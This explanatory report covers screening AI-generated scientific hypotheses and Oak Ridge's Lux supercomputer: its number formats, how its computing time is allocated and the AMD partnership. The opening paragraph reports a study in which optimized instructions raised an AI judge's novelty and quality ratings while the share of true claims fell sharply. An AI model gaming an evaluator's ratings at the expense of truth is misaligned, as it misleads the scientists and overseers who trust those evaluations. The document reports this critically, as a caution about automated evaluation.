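Yang and Shi also had an AI optimizer rewrite the instructions to get higher ratings for novelty and quality from an AI judge. The ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. With a fall of that size, a model that started with 79% of its claims true would end with only 25% to 43% true. The researchers optimized only one set of instructions, but the fall occurred with all three language models they tried and on both tables. This is a reason to be cautious about the automated evaluations of Google's system, because an AI judge's ratings can rise while the share of true hypotheses falls.

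### Screening a thousand proposals

An AI system can write a thousand hypotheses in an afternoon, so a laboratory has to decide which ones to test. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) describes generating hypotheses as a largely solved problem and choosing among them as the harder one.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 proposals are true, which means 50 true and 950 false. A screen, such as a language model or a panel of experts, passes 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones:

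True proposals that pass: 50 × 0.8 = 40

False proposals that pass: 950 × 0.1 = 95

The laboratory has 135 proposals left to test, of which about 30% are true. The screen saved 865 tests but also rejected ten true hypotheses. Although the screen is fairly good, most of the proposals that passed are false because so many of the original ones were.

Better proposals or a better screen would change the result:

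| Situation | Proposals to test | True | Share true | Tests per true hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 20 |
| The screen above | 135 | 40 | 30% | 3.4 |
| Same screen, but 10% of proposals are true | 170 | 80 | 47% | 2.1 |
| Screen passes only 5% of the false ones | About 88 | 40 | 46% | 2.2 |
| Two independent screens like the first | About 42 | 32 | 77% | 1.3 |

The last row applies only if the second screen is independent of the first. Two language models trained on similar text may accept the same well-written mistakes, in which case the second adds little. A simulation, which Oak Ridge is well placed to provide, would probably be more independent because it calculates an answer from physical equations.

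A laboratory that can run only 135 tests would benefit from more proposals only if it could make the screen stricter without losing too many true hypotheses. With 10,000 proposals, the same screen would pass 1,350, and a random 135 of the 1,350 would still contain about 40 true ones.

The screen can be less strict when tests are cheaper. At $10,000 a test, checking all 865 rejected proposals would cost $8.65 million and recover ten true hypotheses, or $865,000 for each one recovered. At $100 a test, that falls to $8,650, which may well be worth paying. Faster tests have a similar effect. If each hypothesis needed one film, Oak Ridge's automated film-growing system, at 21 films a day, could test the 135 proposals in about six and a half days, while a person growing two or three a day would need 45 to 68. The automated system could test all 1,000 in 48 days.

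The percentages in the example above are invented, and the real ones are hard to find out. *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (2026) describes a real screen. An AI system generated 1,465 hypotheses about CAR-T therapy, which modifies a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. GPT-5 rated 240 of them as highly novel, and two immunology cell biologists kept 37 of those, or 2.5% of the original total. GPT-5 was told to ignore whether the hypotheses were correct, and the biologists judged novelty and biological plausibility. The screen therefore doesn't estimate how many of the 37 hypotheses are true, or how many of the 1,428 rejected ones are.

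As with the rare earth map, testing a random sample of the rejected hypotheses would reveal true ones that had been discarded. In the invented example, however, 100 such tests would find only about one true hypothesis.

### Old ideas and plausible mistakes

Critics often object that AI systems rediscover what specialists already know. Language models are trained on published papers, so a hypothesis from one may already be in the literature or be the obvious next step. After FutureHouse announced Robin's result, some people on Twitter called it obvious in retrospect. FutureHouse co-founder Andrew White replied in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that everyone can debate how obvious it was, but "it will be helpful for patients at the end of the pipeline". The team agreed that the result was not a bold leap like those game-playing AI has sometimes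 made.

White has a point about usefulness, although nobody has yet shown that the drug helps patients. Finding a new use for an existing drug is valuable because much is already known about it, including its side effects. The reply is weaker if specialists would have run the same test next month anyway, since the AI then saves only a month.

Google's system proposed a mechanism by which some genetic material spreads between bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had already confirmed the mechanism but not yet published it, so the system couldn't have copied the final answer, though earlier papers from the same group contained parts of it. The best way to test whether an AI has added something would be to ask specialists beforehand to list the experiments they would try next. If the AI's successful proposals were missing from those lists, that would be strong evidence that it had.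 Ratings from language models are a poor substitute. Yang and Shi cite research in which experts disagreed with language models that had rated AI-written research questions as highly novel.

The second common objection is that AI's mistakes are hard to notice because they are well written. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery*, from September 2026, describes a University of Washington class that tried AutoDiscovery, a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them on the data and ranks the results by how much they differ from the model's predictions. One group gave it 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor. About half of its hypotheses were illogical, and none were worth pursuing. With real measurements from reactor physics experiments, it found about 15 possible leads.

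The students concluded that the simulated numbers had misled the system, because it judges how surprising a result is by comparing it with real-world measurements. One class project is limited evidence, but the problem could matter a great deal at Oak Ridge, where Frontier produces enormous amounts of simulated data. An agent there would have to tell whether a pattern in the data comes from nature or from a shortcut in the simulation program.

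Testing can answer this objection because an experiment's result doesn't depend on how well the hypothesis was written, but a test on the original data can repeat the original mistake. Another student group found a correlation suggesting that routine checks on a battery's health might make it age faster. Finding out whether the checks cause the faster aging would take a controlled experiment, with similar batteries checked at different intervals.

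Better ranking of hypotheses may also help. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* reports that a score calculated from a model's internal probabilities ranks hypotheses better than the model does when asked for its opinion.

### Fewer kinds of question, and the time that tests take

If thousands of scientists use the same few language models, they may test the same few ideas. Yang and Shi's results give some support to this worry, since their best method kept returning to a small set of claims. Rules about plausibility can narrow the range of ideas further. In the Tennessee experiment, any growth law that left out time would have scored low under the instructions, even if it described the material correctly.

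The students, by contrast, found AutoDiscovery most useful for suggesting ideas they might not have thought to test. One group used it on six million polymer simulations and found an apparent exception to a decades-old rule about how two methods of estimating an atom's charge disagree. They found no published explanation for the exception. A system can broaden one student's view while making the ideas across a whole field more alike. Measuring the effect on the field requires comparing the proposals that many users receive. Wu and Ghosal's plan to combine models from several fields is one way to get more variety. A laboratory could also reserve some tests for proposals that score badly on plausibility.

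The last objection is that science already has plenty of ideas, and that testing them takes most of the time. If so, an AI agent that only produces hypotheses faster would save little time and lengthen the laboratory's queue of tests. Better hypotheses can save more time because fewer tests are wasted. In the screening example, doubling the share of true proposals cuts the number of tests per true hypothesis from 3.4 to 2.1.

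The Genesis Mission aims to automate the tests as well, and the *Nature* papers on Co-Scientist and Robin both call for closer links to automated laboratories. Simulated tests are the easiest to automate, as Argonne's agents show, but a simulation can test a hypothesis only against the physics programmed into it. Robots can test real materials, but most can do only a few kinds of experiment. Oak Ridge's researchers estimated a 7- to 10-fold gain for growing films, far less than the 100-fold acceleration Berkeley is aiming for.

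Both papers also recommend better access to negative and unpublished results. Scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so language models learn mostly from successes and may keep proposing ideas that somebody has already tried without success. An automated laboratory can record every failure with almost no extra effort. In the screening example, 95 of the 135 tests would fail, and those results could help identify false hypotheses in the next screen.

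## The Lux supercomputer enters service, autumn 2026

Lux, the first large computer that Oak Ridge has added for the Genesis Mission, was working by mid-November 2026, more than half a year later than planned. It can do both kinds of arithmetic that an AI agent needs to test its ideas by simulation. The agent's language model does low-precision calculations on billions of parameters, while the simulation does high-precision calculations on a grid or a set of atoms.

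### From the announcement to the Top500

The Department of Energy announced Lux and a larger machine, Discovery, on 27 October 2025, four weeks before the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission. ORNL planned to deploy Lux in early 2026. FedScoop's *Energy reveals plans for two new AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge* quotes the department's promise of "record speeds" through a new kind of partnership with the chipmaker AMD.

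Lux was still a future system at the computing facility's annual user meeting in June 2026, according to OLCF (2026). That summer, AMD described it as under construction and expected funded projects to start in October. By mid-October, the OLCF documentation included a Lux user guide with sections on connecting to the machine and running jobs.

On 16 November Lux entered the Top500 list in 14th place, at 220.79 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). A machine gets onto the list by running a test program, so a large part of Lux must have been working by then. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described it as live.

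The first project probably started in October or November, though this date is less certain. Before the machine was finished, AMD forecast an October start, and OLCF gives no start date in its description of Lux for prospective users.

It is also unclear which Oak Ridge projects use Lux. AMD lists "research opportunities" in critical minerals, fusion, hydropower, flood response and the power grid. Several of Oak Ridge's nine Genesis projects fit that list, but that does not mean they have been allocated computer time. The water model HydroORBIT would be an obvious candidate, since AMD is one of its partners.

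The results AMD cites come from Frontier. In one case, researchers cut the analysis of plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute. That is more than 10,000 times faster, but AMD doesn't say which computer or method took 168 hours.

### Memory and number formats

Lux has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs, eight in each of its 500-odd nodes. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 128 on each of Frontier's. The largest ORBIT weather model has 113 billion parameters, which take up 226 gigabytes at two bytes each and would fit on one Lux GPU. Training also requires storing information about how to adjust each parameter, which typically brings the total to 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1.8 terabytes for this model. That would still fit on one node.

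OLCF gives three peak speeds for Lux, each for a different number format:

| Format | Peak speed | Next number above 1 | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (64 bits) | 317 petaflops | 1.0000000000000002 | Simulation |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 20 exaflops | 1.125 | Training AI models |
| FP4 (4 bits) | 40 exaflops | 1.5 | Running trained models |

The FP8 figure is 63 times the FP64 one, but this doesn't mean Lux could run a climate simulation 63 times faster by switching formats, because FP8 is much less precise. In the common version of FP8 used for the table, the possible values around 288 are 256, 288 and 320. If those were temperatures in kelvin, a place could be at −17 °C, 15 °C or 47 °C, with nothing in between. FP4 has only 15 different values, from −6 to 6. Developers usually give each small block of FP4 numbers a shared scale, which lets the block represent very large or very small quantities,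 but each number in it still has only 15 possible values.

Neural networks can tolerate this rounding because each output depends on a sum of many products, so the errors partly cancel. Developers also store running totals and a master copy of the parameters in larger formats. In a simulation, however, rounding can erase slow changes, such as the gradual warming of the cell in the earlier example.

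Some scientific calculations can use small formats for most of the work and then correct the answer. To solve 3x = 1, a computer limited to two digits might start with x = 0.33. Calculated precisely, 3 × 0.33 is 0.99, which is 0.01 too low. Dividing that error by 3 gives a correction of about 0.0033, so the new answer is 0.3333. Another round would add more digits.

A test called HPL-MxP applies this approach to the same kind of problem as the Top500 test. Frontier reaches 11.4 exaflops on it, 8.4 times its Top500 score, according to IT-Online. The method works well for large sets of equations, but many simulations spend most of their time on other work.

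The choice of number format also affects claims about AI. Stephen Streiffer, Oak Ridge's director, said Lux would have about three times the AI capacity of current supercomputers (The Star, *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*, 2025). By AMD's specifications, though, Lux peaks at about 10 exaflops in 16-bit numbers, which many developers use for training, while Frontier peaks at nearly 15. A single Lux GPU is more than six times as fast as one of Frontier's cards in that format, but Frontier has over nine times as many. Lux as a whole is faster only in FP8 and FP4, which Frontier's chips don't support.

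All these figures are theoretical peaks. Lux's Top500 score is 70% of its FP64 peak, and OLCF gives no measured speeds for FP8 or FP4.

### Training a model while the simulation runs

Having both kinds of arithmetic on one machine is especially useful for building surrogate models. A team could run 200 simulations of a reactor part, train a surrogate on the results, and find the inputs where its predictions are least certain. It could then run 50 more simulations at those inputs and retrain the surrogate. This approach would need fewer simulations than choosing all the inputs in advance.

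This works poorly if the simulation and the training happen at different sites. Sending a petabyte of results over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, and the team would have to wait for a transfer in every round. Each Lux node has more than 24 terabytes of fast storage, so new results can go into training almost immediately.

Simulations too large for Lux can run on Frontier. OLCF lets Lux partners who also have time on Frontier save the results to Orion, a shared storage system of more than 600 petabytes, and then use Lux to train models on them. This avoids a long data transfer, but partners may still have to wait for time on each machine.

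Lux also has two systems for managing work. Slurm, the usual one on supercomputers, puts jobs in a queue and gives each one some nodes until it finishes. Kubernetes, which is common in commercial data centers, can keep a program running indefinitely. An agent's language model needs to run this way, because otherwise each query would have to wait in the queue. OLCF will adjust the number of nodes under each system according to demand.

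### Who gets the computing time

OLCF has 3.5 million node-hours a year to allocate on Lux. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 400 nodes running continuously:

3,500,000 / 8,760 ≈ 400

That is about 80% of the machine. The rest presumably allows for maintenance, idle time and nodes that have to keep services running.

Half of the allocation goes to the Genesis Mission:

1,750,000 node-hours × 8 GPUs = 14 million GPU-hours

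If the programme's 297 first-year projects shared the Genesis half of Lux equally, each would get about 5,900 node-hours, enough to run one node for eight months. That is plenty for adapting an existing model but very little for training a large one from scratch. A Lux node's peak speed in FP64, the precision used for simulation, is about 3.25 times that of a Frontier node, so the Genesis half is equivalent to roughly 5.7 million Frontier node-hours. A single 40-year run of the climate model SCREAM would need slightly more than that.

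The other half is for paid, proprietary use, which means customers can keep their results private. AMD will use some of this time to develop and test its own products, and will offer some to other organizations, public or private. OLCF already allows export-controlled software and data on Lux, and plans to add the protections required for some military technology and health records.

Buyers must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months. They could use 400 nodes for 18 days or 40 nodes for the whole period. At a hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour, the minimum would cost $2.8 million. The paid half has room for only five such customers at a time, even if AMD uses none of it.

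OLCF claims that no other system offers large numbers of GPUs "without requiring a long-term, reserved commitment", but six months is still a substantial commitment for a small company or a university. Customers can also use their hours on anything from a single node to nearly the whole machine, which is more useful.

### For and against the arrangement with AMD

A Department of Energy official told Reuters, in a story carried by The Star, that the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power. Bloomberg Government's *AMD's AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025) puts the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at $1 billion. That total doesn't show how much AMD contributed to Lux.

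The best argument for the arrangement is that without it, Oak Ridge might have had no new AI machine this year. Both chambers of Congress turned down the $1.2 billion request that would have supported Lux and other systems. Because a company is paying part of the cost, the department can give scientists 14 million GPU-hours a year without buying the whole machine.

Oak Ridge could also benefit from AMD's work on Lux. Much AI software works best on NVIDIA's chips, and one effect was Copilot's early difficulty with AMD's programming language. If AMD's engineers fix problems on Lux, the fixes may also help on Frontier and Discovery, which use AMD GPUs too.

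Lux went from announcement to the Top500 in less than 13 months, while Discovery will take at least two years to arrive. But AMD had already launched Lux's GPUs in June 2025, according to Electronics360's *Lux and Discovery signal DOE's shift to AI-native supercomputing* (2025), whereas Discovery depends on chips that were still in development when the department announced it. An ordinary purchase of existing chips might also have been quick, so Lux's speed is only limited support for the way it was acquired.

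The main objection is that half of a machine at a public laboratory is unavailable for free, open research. Some of the paying customers may do valuable science, but they don't have to publish it. AMD also has a say in who gets time, and may reasonably prefer partners who are likely to buy its chips.

A second objection is that other companies may not have been able to bid for Lux. In its October 2025 announcement, published by OLCF, the department said that Discovery was "part of a competitive procurement process", but presented Lux as the first example of a new approach to partnerships. If no other company could bid, it is hard to know whether the department could have got more computing for its money.

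Comparing the department's cost per GPU-hour with what cloud companies charge would help show whether the public got a good deal. The Genesis half provides 70 million GPU-hours over five years. If the department's share of building and running Lux came to $100 million, each GPU-hour would cost it $1.43, and if it came to $200 million, $2.86. The calculation should include electricity and staff, and subtract whatever customers pay. OLCF doesn't say whether AMD pays the normal rate for its time or receives it in return for its investment, which would also affect the result.

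AMD also offers to help funded teams "demonstrate measurable results and build repeatable success stories for the Genesis Mission". The help may be valuable, but AMD sells the chips and has an interest in how the results look, so somebody else should measure them.

### Lux, Frontier and Discovery

Lux does not replace Frontier, which is about six times as fast on the TOP500 test. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists Frontier at 1.353 exaflops, third in the June ranking.

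| | Frontier | Lux | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | Since 2022 | Since autumn 2026 | Delivery due in 2028 |
| Top500 score | 1,353 petaflops | 220.79 petaflops | – |
| Memory per GPU | 128 GB | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| Memory speed per GPU | 3.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.6 TB/s |

Lux's rank gives little indication of how it compares with the largest AI machines, because companies don't have to submit theirs to the list. Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that the November list had the fewest new systems in 33 years, as AI data centers took up new hardware.

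Memory speed limits many simulations, as the AXPY example showed. In that operation, one of Frontier's cards can process at most 133 billion pairs of numbers a second, while a Lux GPU could process 333 billion and a Discovery GPU about 817 billion. A program that fits on a few hundred GPUs should therefore run much faster on Lux. The largest simulations are still better suited to Frontier, because its roughly 38,000 cards can together move nearly four times as much data per second as all of Lux.

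Arthur Lorenzon, a Brazilian computer scientist who uses Frontier, found further signs of this bottleneck. He told OLCF that tuning the GPUs' operating frequency can save about 25% of the energy for some applications without slowing them down. The likely reason is that the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

Discovery is meant to succeed Frontier as the laboratory's main machine for simulation and AI. AMD promises "full native FP64", meaning the chips do 64-bit arithmetic directly instead of building it from smaller formats. Electronics360 reports that Discovery should deliver far more output for roughly the same power costs, and that it keeps Frontier's programming environment, which would spare scientists another major rewrite of their code. OLCF expects "significantly greater performance than Frontier", but Streiffer said in 2025 that he couldn't predict how much greater.

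Discovery's date is also uncertain. In its account of the June meeting, OLCF wrote that Discovery would be available in 2028, but The Star and Electronics360 reported that it would arrive in 2028 and open to users in 2029. Lux was late even with chips already on the market, so 2029 is the safer assumption. Nine teams are already preparing their programs for Discovery.
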